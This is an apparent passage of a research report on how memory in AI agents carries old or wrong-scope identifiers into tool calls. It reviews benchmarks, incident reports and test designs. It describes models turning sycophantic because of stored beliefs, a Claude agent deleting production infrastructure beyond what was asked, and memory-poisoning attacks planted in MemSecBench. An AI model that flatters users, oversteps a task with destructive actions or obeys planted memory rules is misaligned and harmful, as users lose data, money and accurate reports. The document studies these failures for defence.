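On Qwen3-8B, a small model, several memory systems made the problem much worse. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every system stayed within 5 points of the rate with the full conversation. One would expect such variation if the error depends on how a model weighs information it already has. With Mem0 and LightMem, however, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the task fell from 70% to about 13% while the sycophancy rate hardly changed, so most of those wrong answers must have had another cause.

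In another task in the benchmark, the user has changed a preference, so the model may have to choose between the old and new versions as it would between two IDs. Using Mem0, Qwen3-8B answered 53% of these questions correctly when the search returned only the new version and 26% when it returned both. A-Mem returned both versions in 99% of cases, and the model answered 24% of those correctly. The questions for which Mem0 found both versions may have been harder anyway, so the old version may not explain the whole difference. The model matters here too. Given the full conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 78% correctly and Qwen3-8B 28%.

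Xiang and colleagues also tried to correct DeepSeek-V4-Flash with instructions. Telling it to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, especially if the model had the full conversation. But it reduced performance by 13% to 21% on questions where the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average with every kind of memory they tried, so a developer shouldn't count on that question to catch a wrong account.

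### Stored beliefs and preferences as anchors

Even a memory that is irrelevant to the task can bias a model's output towards what the memory contains, an effect known as anchoring. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has published two studies of related effects. A conference abstract for *Recalling Too Well* reports that models with memory systems matched users' irrelevant stored preferences in 87% to 91% of creative outputs, compared with 47% to 55% when models used the ordinary chat history.

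The main experiments in the full paper concern mistaken beliefs. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, took 598 questions about science, medicine and morality and generated a conversation for each in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They gave the conversation to a memory system, let it extract notes, and then asked the model the original question. Let $y_i^0$ be the model's answer to question $i$ without any history, $\hat{y}_i$ the correct answer, $y_i^*$ the answer that the misconception suggests, and $y_i$ the answer with memory. Their measure is

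$$\text{Sycophancy} = P(y_i = y_i^* \mid y_i^0 = \hat{y}_i)$$

This is the share of originally correct answers that switched to the user's mistaken one. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| | Chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral questions | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The company behind Zep disputes the interpretation. Its *Sycophancy is a design choice* points out that the test prompt told the model to answer "solely" from the retrieved memories, and attributes much of the remaining effect to Mem0 discarding the assistant's messages. Zep has a commercial interest, but an experiment in the paper supports part of its objection. On moral questions, replacing the memory prompt with a minimal one reduced sycophancy from 31.2% to 27.7%. When the model received the original conversation instead of extracted notes,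 sycophancy was 12.6% with the minimal prompt and 21.4% with the memory prompt. Both the extracted notes and the way a harness introduces them therefore affect sycophancy. A heading that tells the model to rely on its memories could lead it to give client A's number too much weight.

Writer's other study, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models as agents. It gave them financial questions along with invented user preferences that contradicted the reference answers, placed either directly in the prompt or in the reply of a simulated memory tool. On questions about company filings, accuracy changed as follows.

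| | No added text | Neutral text | Preferences in the prompt | Preferences from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 83% | 49% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 24% | 39% |

Following a user's preference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers also counted how often a model acknowledged the preference's influence. In a second benchmark, where agents had to find documents and calculate the answers, GPT-5.2 acknowledged preferences from the memory tool in 2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) claims that most models in this condition failed to acknowledge the influence in more than 90% of their errors, but the paper's own figures show this for only four of the eight. Users of those four would get almost no hint that an old preference had affected the result.

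### From answers to account numbers

None of these tests measures whether an agent put the right account ID into a tool call, so applying their results to the two-account example is an inference.

A model writes a tool call in the same way as an answer, from the same context, so if an old fact can dominate an answer, it could also dominate a tool call. Common sense is also less help in catching a wrong ID. A model can work out that someone with a broken leg won't cycle to work, but nothing about the digits 417-220-9035 suggests client A. The tool also requires an account ID, whereas an answer can leave out a remembered preference. Suresh Babu and Indukuri found, in tests without memory, that models do choose wrong targets in tool calls.

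There are also good reasons for doubt. The changes in STALE are deliberately hidden, and a line giving the selected client's name and ID is much plainer than a remark about utilities in Portland. Plain statements seem to help. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' moral conversations admitted their mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Models also often fail to act on what they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) reports that even the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they recalled. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, which did test tool calls, searches often returned another customer's record, but the agent accessed the wrong customer's data no more often than it did without memory.

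It is plausible that a model sometimes uses the remembered ID even when it also has the selected one, but these studies don't show how often. It may be rare with a strong model and a clearly labelled selection. Errors caused by a missing selection or a name without an ID don't depend on this inference, because the model then has no correct ID to use.

### Why the advertising platform accepts the call

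After the model has written the wrong ID, the harness sends the advertising platform a request with the employee's credentials, the account ID and the new amount. The platform confirms that the credentials are genuine, that the account exists and that this employee may change its budget. Let $P$ be the set of permitted combinations of user, operation and account. For user $u$, operation $o$ and the account $\hat{e}$ in the call, the permission check passes if

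$$(u, o, \hat{e}) \in P$$

The action is correct only if $\hat{e} = e^*$, where $e^*$ is the account the employee selected. She works for both clients, so $P$ contains her permission to edit either account, and the check passes for both. The check establishes that she may change client A's budget, but not that she wants to.

The platform can't make the missing comparison because the request doesn't contain the user's selection, $e^*$, which exists only in the agency's interface. Even if the harness sent $e^*$, the platform couldn't refuse every mismatch, because people have legitimate reasons to change an account other than the one on their screen. For example, the agency might run a script that updates all its clients' budgets at once.

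A mistyped ID would be less dangerous than client A's real ID, because the platform would reject it. The harness would pass the error message to the model, which could then look for the right account or ask the employee. With client A's real ID, the platform replies that the daily budget of 417-220-9035 is now $600. This matches the call, and nothing in the reply indicates a mistake, so the model tells the employee that the work is done. The platform's log shows an authorized change under her name.

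The permission check would stop the call if the employee had lost her access to client A since day 1, or if the harness used credentials valid only for client B. Like a tool with a fixed account, such credentials would restrict the request to the selected client. Without such a restriction, the check gives less protection to users who can edit more accounts. If an agency employee has access to thirty accounts, the check would allow changes to any of the twenty-nine she hasn't selected.

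## What forms does the error take, and what else looks like it?

In the two-account example, the advertising platform accepts the wrong call because client A's account exists and the employee has access to it. Some other remembered identifiers produce an error message, and others pass a check that would catch this one. The outcome depends on what is wrong with the identifier and on whether the call reads, changes or deletes something.

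### The forms

An identifier may be out of date. Suppose client B moved its advertising to account 883-104-5562 in the spring, but the agent's note still gives the old account. If the platform has closed that account, a call to change the budget fails and the agent can look for the new account. If the old account is still open, the call succeeds, and the only sign of the error is that the budget in the new account hasn't changed. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, includes an example of this error. A supplier's document contains payment instructions that are valid only until June 30. The agent saves them without the date, and on July 13 it pays an invoice to the obsolete account.

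An identifier may also be current but belong to another client, as in the two-account example. Either the note has no scope, or it has one and the model uses the number anyway. The employee can see that client B's budget is still $80. The agent's report may reveal the error too if it includes the amounts, because "raised from $500 to $600" doesn't fit a client with a budget of $80. If the two clients had similar budgets, the amounts would not reveal the error.

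A mixed call combines the right account with an old identifier for something inside an account. Suppose the agent worked on client A's campaign 55120 on day 1, and the employee now asks it to pause client B's spring campaign:

```
pause_campaign(account_id="883-104-5562", campaign_id="55120")
```

The account ID comes from the active selection and the campaign ID from memory. This can happen if the harness updates the account when the user switches clients but keeps other IDs from the previous account. A platform that checks whether the campaign belongs to the account will reject the call. A platform that gives every campaign a unique number and checks only that number will pause client A's campaign. If each account numbers its own campaigns, 55120 might be an unrelated campaign of client B's, and the platform would pause that one instead of the spring campaign.

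Files can cause more trouble. If an agent working in client B's account uploads a customer list it remembers from its work for client A, client B receives client A's data. A safeguard that checks only whether the account ID matches the selected account would allow the upload, because the account is the right one.

Finally, the agent may read from the wrong account without changing anything. Suppose the employee asks how much client B could have spent in the last 30 days, and the agent multiplies the daily budget under client A's ID by 30. It reports $15,000 instead of $2,400. The platform's log shows only that someone with access looked at client A's settings, but someone who knows client B might notice that the figure is too high. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment for agents, describes a similar mistake in *Chat history and Knowledge should be scoped to workspace, not shared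 globally*. The user asked the agent for the next step in a project and got a roadmap that included features of a different project.

### Checking the list against MemSecBench

Each of MemSecBench's 310 test cases plants a harmful rule in the agent's memory in one session. A later, ordinary request tests whether the agent acts on the rule. Chen, Xie and colleagues sort the cases into seven categories by the mechanism that best explains the failure. Four of the categories apply directly to remembered identifiers.

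| MemSecBench category | What goes wrong | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal validity | The agent treats expired information as current | Client B's former account |
| Scope or condition | A rule or note loses the limits within which it was right | "Ad account: 417-220-9035", saved without "for client A" |
| Semantic association | The agent applies a memory to the wrong entity because of a similarity or ambiguity | "Client A's ad account: 417-220-9035", used for client B |
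| Action binding | Remembered content goes into an action without enough validation | Client A's campaign ID in a call for client B |

When an agent uses another client's account number from a note in memory, the error can be one of scope or of semantic association, depending on whether the note names the number's owner. The resulting call is the same either way, so an investigator has to read the note to tell which error occurred. The remedy also depends on the note, because adding the client's name would repair only a note that lacks it.

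Action binding overlaps with the other categories because every wrong call contains a remembered value that nobody checked. It describes the mixed call best, since the note about campaign 55120 may be accurate and complete.

Reading from the wrong account has no category of its own. MemSecBench classifies harm separately from mechanism, and a wrong read can have any of the causes in the table. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if an outside service records the consequence, which excludes a misleading report that stays in the agent's own files.

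The remaining three categories cover untrusted sources, failed corrections and harmful combinations of memories. The last suggests a form missing from the list above, the false note. When a memory system merges its notes on the two clients, it could produce "Client B's ad account: 417-220-9035". Unlike a stale note, this one was never true. It also names the selected client, so a harness that retrieved only notes about client B would still retrieve it. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the number with a reliable source, such as the agency's own list of client accounts.

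MemSecBench can't show how common any of these forms is in ordinary use, because Chen, Xie and colleagues wrote the planted rules to cause harm and gave the later tasks enough in common with them to make retrieval likely. Across 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, the attacks succeeded in 50.3% of cases on average. Agents retrieved the planted rule in 76.1% of cases, but it influenced their decisions in only 53.7%.

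### From a misleading report to a deletion

The damage from a wrong account ID depends on the operation. The table lists operations from least to most harmful in a typical case.

| What the agent does with client A's account | Result | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the budget for client B's report | The report is wrong | A corrected report, if nobody has acted on the first one |
| Raises the daily budget from $500 to $600 | Client A may spend up to $100 more per day | Resetting the budget, which doesn't recover money already spent |
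| Publishes client B's advertisement there | The public sees it under client A's name | Removing the advertisement, which people may already have seen |
| Deletes a campaign | Client A loses the campaign and perhaps its history | A backup, if one exists |

Individual cases can depart from this order. If the employee sends client B a report containing client A's figures, she can't take the disclosure back, whereas a platform might restore a deleted campaign in a minute. The time until someone notices also matters, since the higher budget could cost client A up to $900 in nine days.

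When AI Goes Wrong, a website about AI failures, describes a case in which Claude deleted a developer's production infrastructure using old identifiers. The developer was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages, and had asked Claude to delete only some newly created duplicates. According to the website, Claude unpacked an archived folder, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production infrastructure. Claude then ran Terraform's command for destroying everything on the list. The developer lost the production database, the servers and the automatic database snapshots, though AWS later found an internal snapshot.

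The old identifiers came from an archived file, not the agent's memory. The agent also used a different operation from the one the developer had asked for, so this was more than an entity binding failure. But an old note that listed production resources could expose those resources to the same risk.

### Reports of knowledge crossing between projects

Antigravity stores what its agent learns as Knowledge Items. In *Workspace knowledge items exposed in a new workspace*, a post on Google's developer forum, Sam_Rexford reports that the agent used items from one workspace in a new one. It kept trying to set up the new project with the other project's rules and to use the other project's domains and APIs, even though Rexford had switched off the agent's access to files outside the workspace.

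Domain names are identifiers, so this comes close to the two-account example. But Rexford describes having to fight the agent's attempts and doesn't report a completed action on the other project. Another user replied that the sharing seemed intentional and quoted Google's documentation, which says that knowledge lets the agent "build upon previous work across conversations." Rexford answered that this makes sense for several conversations about one project but is strange across workspaces. It's unclear from the quoted phrase whether Google meant knowledge to cross from one workspace to another.

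Another user in the thread reports an actual change, which was "completely inappropriate for the workspace I was in". The user believes it was based on a conversation from another workspace but doesn't show the change or the stored item, so the cause is unconfirmed. The wording suggests that the agent made the change in the workspace the user had open. If so, the agent acted on the right project but brought in the wrong content, which is a memory fault but not a wrong-context action.

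This user also tried a remedy that someone suggested in the thread, a written rule telling the agent not to use knowledge from other projects, and reports that it didn't work. The user quotes output from the model, Gemini 3 Flash, that calls the rule "a failure" and apologizes for breaking it. This output is weak evidence because a model can't observe how the harness selected the text in its context, so its explanation of such an error is partly a guess. The user doesn't say which information crossed over after the rule was in place.

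The user who received the mixed roadmap has had more success with a written rule. Each project has a file that identifies the project and instructs the agent not to refer to the other one. "It works but it's duct tape," the user writes. The two users worded their rules differently, and neither reports a systematic test, so their experiences are weak evidence of how reliable such rules are.

The same user also looked through Antigravity's folder and found that it stores conversations and Knowledge Items from all workspaces together. Other users can check this on their own computers, which makes it better evidence than the model's apology. The shared storage explains how knowledge could reach the wrong project, but it doesn't prove that a particular stored item caused the mixed roadmap.

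### An outdated cloud region

The clearest account of an outdated identifier is in *I Gave My Agent Persistent Memory*, by a developer named Imoto. Imoto's team had moved its staging database, used for testing, from the cloud region us-east-1 to ap-northeast-1. For a week, the agent kept writing deployment commands for the old region. The commands looked reasonable because the team had used that region, but it no longer contained anything. Imoto reports no damage and doesn't say whether anyone ran the commands.

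Imoto read the agent's memory file and concluded that the agent had saved the region while it was still correct. But the dates don't quite fit, because the database moved in February and Imoto didn't give the agent persistent memory until March. The agent could have picked up the old region from earlier conversations or files, but then the note was already false when the agent wrote it. The post includes no logs that would settle this, and it doesn't name the product, so there is no statement from the maker to compare with Imoto's account.

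Correcting the agent didn't always help. The agent sometimes updated the note, but other times it added a second note that contradicted the first. In one case, it merged the two notes into a summary that kept the wrong region. MemSecBench would class this as a failed correction.

The agent had also recorded that Imoto approved a migration plan. Imoto traces this to a message about the plan's general shape, which said "yeah that approach makes sense." Like the false note about client B's account, this record was never true. An agent that acted on it could run the migration on the right database and still do something the user had rejected.

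### When the harness supplies the wrong project

Some errors look like carry-over, but the agent's memory doesn't cause them. In *Agents randomly switching workspace*, a thread from August 2026, users of the code editor Cursor report that they select one project and the agent starts in another. In the same thread, Cursor confirmed the fault. One user had opened a chat from a folder called domainforge, but the harness gave the agent a description of another folder, workforge.

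Another user in the thread says changes went to the wrong project and disrupted a production server. Cursor treated this as serious but didn't confirm the details. On a third user's Mac, the selection jumped back to a recently used project every time the user opened a new chat. This could easily be mistaken for an agent remembering too much. In the domainforge case, the wrong project was in the part of the context that describes the current project, so the agent was following what looked like the user's selection, and deleting its notes would not have helped.

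The harness can also mix information from two open projects. In *IDE Context Leak*, a user on Google's forum reports that an assistant received project A as its assigned workspace and a file from project B as the active document. An edit based on both would resemble a mixed call, but neither the workspace nor the file would come from memory. The user warns that code could end up in the wrong project but doesn't describe a case where it did.

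In *Agent browser_tabs attaches to Home/empty-window Browser Tabs from a different project workspace*, the wrong identifier came from a tool. A Cursor user found that an agent working on one project could control a browser tab belonging to another workspace, whose ID appears in the tab's identifier in the logs. Cursor explained that all agents in a window share one browser tab, which the software reassigns to whichever agent is active. If the agent doesn't specify a tab, the tool uses the one it last interacted with. The tool call may then contain no wrong ID, because the browser tool chooses the target after the model writes the call.

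The hardest case to classify is *Cross-chat /&lt;agent&gt; bug*, another report from a Cursor user. In new chats, the agent kept reading a code repository that the user had asked about three to five chats earlier. When the user asked why, the agent quoted text from its context that included the opening messages of three other chats. This is some evidence that the messages were there, because a model can quote its context and the user recognized the requests. But it doesn't show how they got there. Cursor said that it "looks like a session isolation issue" and asked for the session's ID. The forum later closed the thread automatically, with no cause given for the bug. If the user is right, old instructions carried over through a fault in the harness, not through a note that the agent had saved.

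### Similar names, invented data and retained copies

An agent can confuse two objects without remembering either from an earlier session. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes what happened to Shane Mac, a startup's chief executive. He had one Grok Bot agent with access to his bank accounts and another connected to Slack, where his company's staff chat, but his balances still appeared in a company chat. Mac later wrote that the agent had confused similarly named chat groups after an ambiguous instruction, and said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. The agent's own explanation, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period," described the error but not its cause.

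Data that appears to come from another user's account may be a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* describes internal posts, reviewed by Reuters, in which Meta employees reported problems with the company's consumer agent, Muse. During a chat about fishing weather, Muse told one employee that he had $2,722.58 in one bank account and $5,899.57 in another. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances were someone else's. Meta said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right.

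A member of Meta's team gave a more specific explanation in an internal post, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). Muse had instructions that pushed it to write to users between sessions, and these seemed to lead it to invent messages. This is plausible, since a model that has to write when it has no news may make some up. But Meta has reason to prefer this explanation, because the alternative is that it disclosed customers' bank balances.

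An outsider could test the two explanations by checking whether the balances matched a real customer's accounts on that day. If both matched to the cent, invention would be an unlikely explanation. A similar check works for the two-account example. An invented ten-digit account number would probably match no account, but 417-220-9035 exactly matches the number in the saved note. If Muse did show real balances from other people's accounts, it disclosed one user's data to another, which is a different error from carrying information over within one user's work.

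In a case from the AI Incident Database, Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected the personal assistant Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarized her emails. It might still have had access to the account, or it might have kept copies. The last email it had stored was from before she disconnected it, which points to copies. The assistant hadn't confused two accounts, because the emails were her own. It had kept using information after she withdrew its access to the source, much as an agent might keep a client's account number after the agency has stopped working for that client.

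### The missing log

None of these reports includes a log showing an identifier passing from a saved note into a call that changed the wrong object. Imoto had the memory file and the wrong commands but published no record connecting them. The Cursor user with the shared browser tab published logs, but they pointed to a fault in the browser tool.

This doesn't mean the error is rare. Documenting it would require the note as it stood before the task, the text the harness sent to the model, the user's selection and the finished call. The agency employee would see only that client A's budget had changed under her name, and she might reasonably conclude that she had clicked on the wrong client.

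## What evidence shows that memory is the cause, and how often?

A complete log could show whether an old note caused a particular wrong change, but an experiment is needed to measure how often memory causes such errors.

### What the log has to contain

Besides the note, the text sent to the model, the active selection and the finished call, the log should record when the harness saved the note and which object changed. For day 9, it might look like this:

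```
STORED ITEM      "Ad account: 417-220-9035"
                 saved day 1, session_0412
TEXT SENT        full prompt, with the item above and
                 "Selected client: Client B, 883-104-5562"
SELECTION        883-104-5562, from the interface, 10:02
TOOL CALL        update_daily_budget(
                 account_id="417-220-9035", amount_usd=600)
OBJECT CHANGED   417-220-9035, daily budget $500 to $600
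```

The note's date shows that the number was in the store before the task began. The log should also include the text that the harness sent to the model, because a note can be in the store without reaching the model. It should record the selection directly from the interface, because the prompt may misstate it, as happened to the Cursor user whose editor described the wrong project to the agent. It should record the changed object separately, because a tool can fill in a default or choose a target after the model has written the call.

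According to *Memorix* (2026), current memory systems give the agent an assembled context but keep no record of it. The log needs a copy of the text, not just the path of the notes file, because the agent may rewrite the file the next day.

Some research systems keep better records. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work over several sessions, describes an append-only record that lists every memory read and write alongside the tool calls, file edits and test results. The record remains intact even if the memory system later merges or hides the notes. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a time, a scope and a source to each stored item, and describes each action by its tool, operation, target, arguments and scope. A program could compare the two scopes to detect that a note about client A went into an action for client B. With complete logs,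 however, the agency would hold a second copy of its clients' data and have to protect it.

With such a log, an investigator can search everything the model read for 417-220-9035. If the number appears only in the note, the note was almost certainly the source. If a tool had also returned a list of the employee's accounts, the number could have come from either the note or the list.

### A controlled test

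An experiment can separate the two sources by changing only the note. Suppose the harness always gives the model client B's name and ID, and a tool that lists every account the employee may edit. The model then always has the right ID, but it can still choose a wrong account without any notes. The developer runs the same requests under four conditions, on test accounts where no money is at stake.

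| Condition | Account number in the note | Selected account | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | None | Client B | Wrong targets that occur anyway |
| Matching | 883-104-5562 (client B) | Client B | The effect of a correct note |
| Contradicting | 417-220-9035 (client A) | Client B | The effect of a conflict |
| Replaced | 562-318-7740 (client C) | Client B | Whether the wrong target follows the note |

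The memory-off condition is necessary because agents also choose wrong targets without memory, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri found.

In the last condition, the note contains client C's ID. Client C's account has to exist and the employee has to have access to it, or the platform would reject the call. If the wrong changes move from client A's account to client C's, the note supplied the ID. If they stay on client A's account, the ID comes from somewhere else, such as a default in the tool's registration.

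The developer should restore the budgets and the notes after every run, because an agent that saves client B's number in the first run would have an easier second run. The score should depend on which account changed, not on what the agent reported. The developer should also count separately the runs in which the agent asks a question or stops, because an agent that never acts would otherwise get a perfect score.

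*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026), a benchmark of memory in scientific work, uses pairs of cases that differ in one stored value. It also compares the effect of correcting a wrong value exactly with that of an equally large edit to something irrelevant. At the agency, the irrelevant edit could change the note about bullet points in reports. If that edit also changed which account the agent chose, the agent would be reacting to small changes in the prompt rather than to the account number.

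Suppose the agent changes the wrong account in 18 of 200 runs with the contradicting note, and in 3 of 200 with memory off. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones:

$$\frac{18}{200} - \frac{3}{200} = 9\% - 1.5\% = 7.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The usual approximation for the difference between two proportions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12 percentage points. The test would be good evidence that the note causes errors, but the extra errors could affect anywhere from one run in thirty to one in nine. About 15 of the 18 errors would be due to the note, though the comparison can't identify which 15. The replaced condition helps identify which errors come from the note. If it produced 17 wrong targets, 15 on client C's account and 2 on client A's, the 15 would be attributed to the note.

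### When nothing goes wrong

A developer may also run the test and see no errors at all. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 runs without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If an agent met 1,000 such conflicts a week, that rate would mean up to 15 wrong changes. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 error-free runs.

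*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a large effect of memory in an experiment with few runs. The researchers built a small code repository with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code indicated which. Agents that had a note of the decision from an earlier session chose the approved module in all five runs, and agents without the note chose the other one in all five. Both models tested gave this result.

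Chance would rarely produce so clean a split, so the note clearly made a difference. But after five runs without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is still 45%. (The approximation gives 60%, but it is poor for so few runs.) The runs may not have been independent. The agents without the note called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed, but ten independent guesses between two equally likely options would all be wrong only once in 1,024 attempts, so the models probably shared a leaning towards one module. A developer can learn little about other requests by repeating a single one, so a test for the agency should vary the clients, the wording and the operation.

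### Changing one record in a coding agent's memory

Peng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the controlled test. They gave 150 coding tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these, 125 required an operation and 25 required the agent to stop safely. For each task, they compared runs in which one memory record was correct, corrupted or missing, while the other records, the task and the starting files stayed the same.

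| Record that mattered for the task | Correct and safe outcomes | Required operations completed | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Missing | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

Only the record differed, so it must have caused the difference in results, apart from random variation between runs. The three rows correspond to the matching, contradicting and memory-off conditions, and they show why a test needs both comparison conditions. A corrupted record raised the rate of unsafe actions by 43 points compared with a correct record, but by only 33 compared with no record. Deleting the record made the agent safer but left it unable to do most of the work, because the record held information the task required.

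The records stated facts such as whether a code branch was protected. Given an outdated record, the agent proposed overwriting the history of a protected branch. These cases don't involve a choice between two account numbers in the same prompt. The researchers also chose records that determined the right action, so the 42.7% is the rate of harm when such a record is wrong, not an estimate of how often agents with memory act unsafely.

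Their definition of the failure does cover the two-account example. Let $\hat{r}$ be the stored record, $\hat{a}$ the action that the agent proposes with it, and $a^*$ the action it would propose with a valid record in its place. Leaving out some of their notation, memory has caused a failure if

$$D(\hat{r}) = 1 \;\wedge\; \hat{a} \neq a^* \;\wedge\; J(\hat{a}) = 0$$

$D$ is 1 if the record's value is wrong or if the record doesn't apply to the current task. Client A's account number is correct, but it doesn't apply to the task on day 9, so $D$ is 1. $J$ is 0 if the action leaves the task undone or breaks a safety rule. The middle condition tests for causation by excluding cases in which the agent would have chosen the same wrong action with a valid record.

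Peng and colleagues also apply the idea to single actions. Before the agent acts, their system removes or changes one memory record, has the model plan again, and checks whether the operation, target, arguments or scope changed. This is a small version of the replaced condition, and an investigator could use it on a logged error. Because a model's output can vary between runs with the same input, one changed plan is weak evidence, and the investigator should repeat both versions.

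The researchers also looked for similar errors in real use. In 100 coding sessions from a public collection, a model identified 60 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it, with a visible consequence. After the researchers checked the cited passages and their order, 40 cases remained. These counts don't give a reliable rate of memory errors, because a model chose the candidates, most of the sessions came from one family of agents, and the old information may not have come from a saved note.

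Singh ran later coding sessions with and without memory. The tasks depended on something from an earlier session that the agent couldn't infer, such as a reviewer's rule for one module. Agents passed 21 of 180 tests without memory, 82 with a plain record of earlier events, and 97 with one configuration of Mem0. An earlier round of the benchmark found an over-scope rate of 16.7% (378 of 2,268) and a stale-use rate of 20.0% (756 of 3,780). Judging by their names, these rates measure the errors at issue. However, they are exactly a sixth and a fifth, which may mean that the same checks failed in every run. If so, the rates reflect the mix of test cases more than the behaviour of agents.

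### Wrong arguments from forgetting

A wrong argument can also come from remembering too little. In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can fill in a tool's arguments from earlier conversations. They wrote a complete tool call using facts from a long history, then a request that left those facts out, such as one to book "that flight". They kept a task only if a model without the history failed to reconstruct the call. This produced 400 tasks, and human reviewers judged 91.3% of a sample to depend on memory.

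The researchers tested seven memory systems with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. They scored the arguments from 0 to 100 with F1, which combines the share of supplied arguments that were right with the share of required arguments that the agent got right. Agents scored 10.0 without retrieval, 30.7 with the best of several search methods, and still only 53.8 when the researchers supplied the right memories directly.

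Shen and colleagues sorted the errors into five classes:

- The search missed the information.
- The search found it, but the model didn't use it.
- The model invented a value or overrode the tool's default.
- A long value got damaged on the way, for instance by losing characters.
- The model chose the wrong tool.

The first class of error was the largest even in the strongest systems, though the second class made up a larger share of errors in better systems. At the agency, either kind of error could leave the agent without client B's number even though it is in the store. If the agent then picked another account from a list, an investigator might conclude that an irrelevant memory had caused the mistake, when the memory system had failed to supply the right number.

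The third class is closest to carry-over. When nobody had specified a value, models often made up a plausible one, sometimes influenced by irrelevant details from the long history. Models were especially likely to corrupt long identifiers such as web addresses.

Mem2ActBench makes a controlled comparison between agents with memory turned off and agents given a matching note. It can't test a contradicting note, because the researchers removed conflicting facts from the histories before writing the tasks. The test ends once the agent writes the tool call, so no account or other object changes.

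### Harmless conversations that alter later results

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested contradicting information that passed from one user to another. Their agents ran on GPT-4o and served several users with one shared memory. In each case, one user made a reasonable request with a condition that applied only to that user's work, and a later user made a related request without that condition. The researchers ran the later task with and without the earlier conversation in memory.

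In one case, a user and the agent agreed that the Slack channel #general was for official announcements and that meeting notes belonged in #random. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was #general, but the agent posted in #random because it misapplied the rule it remembered. This is close to the two-account example, since the agent used the right operation on the wrong object, but here the memory was a rule about channels that came from a colleague's work.

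The other tests used two databases of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III. In one test, a user asked for a patient's number of hospital visits to be given as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who wanted the actual number got "nonzero". Across the three settings, the earlier conversations changed 57% to 71% of later results.

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They wrote 34 earlier conversations that could mislead the agent, paired each with up to three related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent could do correctly without the earlier conversation. This is a sound way to show that memory is the cause, because it leaves few other explanations for a failure. Ordinary work would contain far fewer such pairs.

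Yang and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite each conversation before the harness stores it. The model keeps the task, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, local definitions and special procedures. If it can't separate what to keep from what to remove, the harness stores nothing.

| Setting | What the agents shared | Results changed, no cleaning | Results changed, with cleaning |
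|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Conversations | 57% | 6% |
| eICU | Questions, notes and program code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III | Questions, notes and program code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well on conversations but not on stored code. The model removed the sentence explaining a rule but left the code that carried it out, and the agent copied that code for the next user. Special procedures were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program instead of one line. The agency would face the same problem if the agent saved a script for client A containing `account_id = "417-220-9035"`, because cleaning the notes would leave the number in the script.

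There is also reason to doubt that this method would catch the number in an ordinary note, because the rewriting model keeps facts, and an account number is a fact. The agency would need the model to keep the words "for client A" with the number, but the method aims to remove local conditions.

Many of the altered results came with no warning to the user. Nearly all failures in the eICU tests were confident wrong answers. In the MIMIC-III tests, 41% of failures produced no answer, which a user would at least notice.

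### Memories that intrude on unrelated requests

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also examines tool arguments, but with personal preferences in memory. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks for a large merge of product catalogues, and the agent sets the validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The researchers ran 105 scenarios with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, and measured the share of critical arguments that were worse than in the run without memory. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 5% to 12% with neutral memories and from 38% to 83% with biased memories.

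The neutral memories in the controlled test show how much having any notes at all affects the result. To test whether shared wording explained the effect, Dabas and colleagues also moved the biased memories to other scenarios. After the move, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4, so the match between a memory's words and the tool's options mattered a lot for GPT-5.4.

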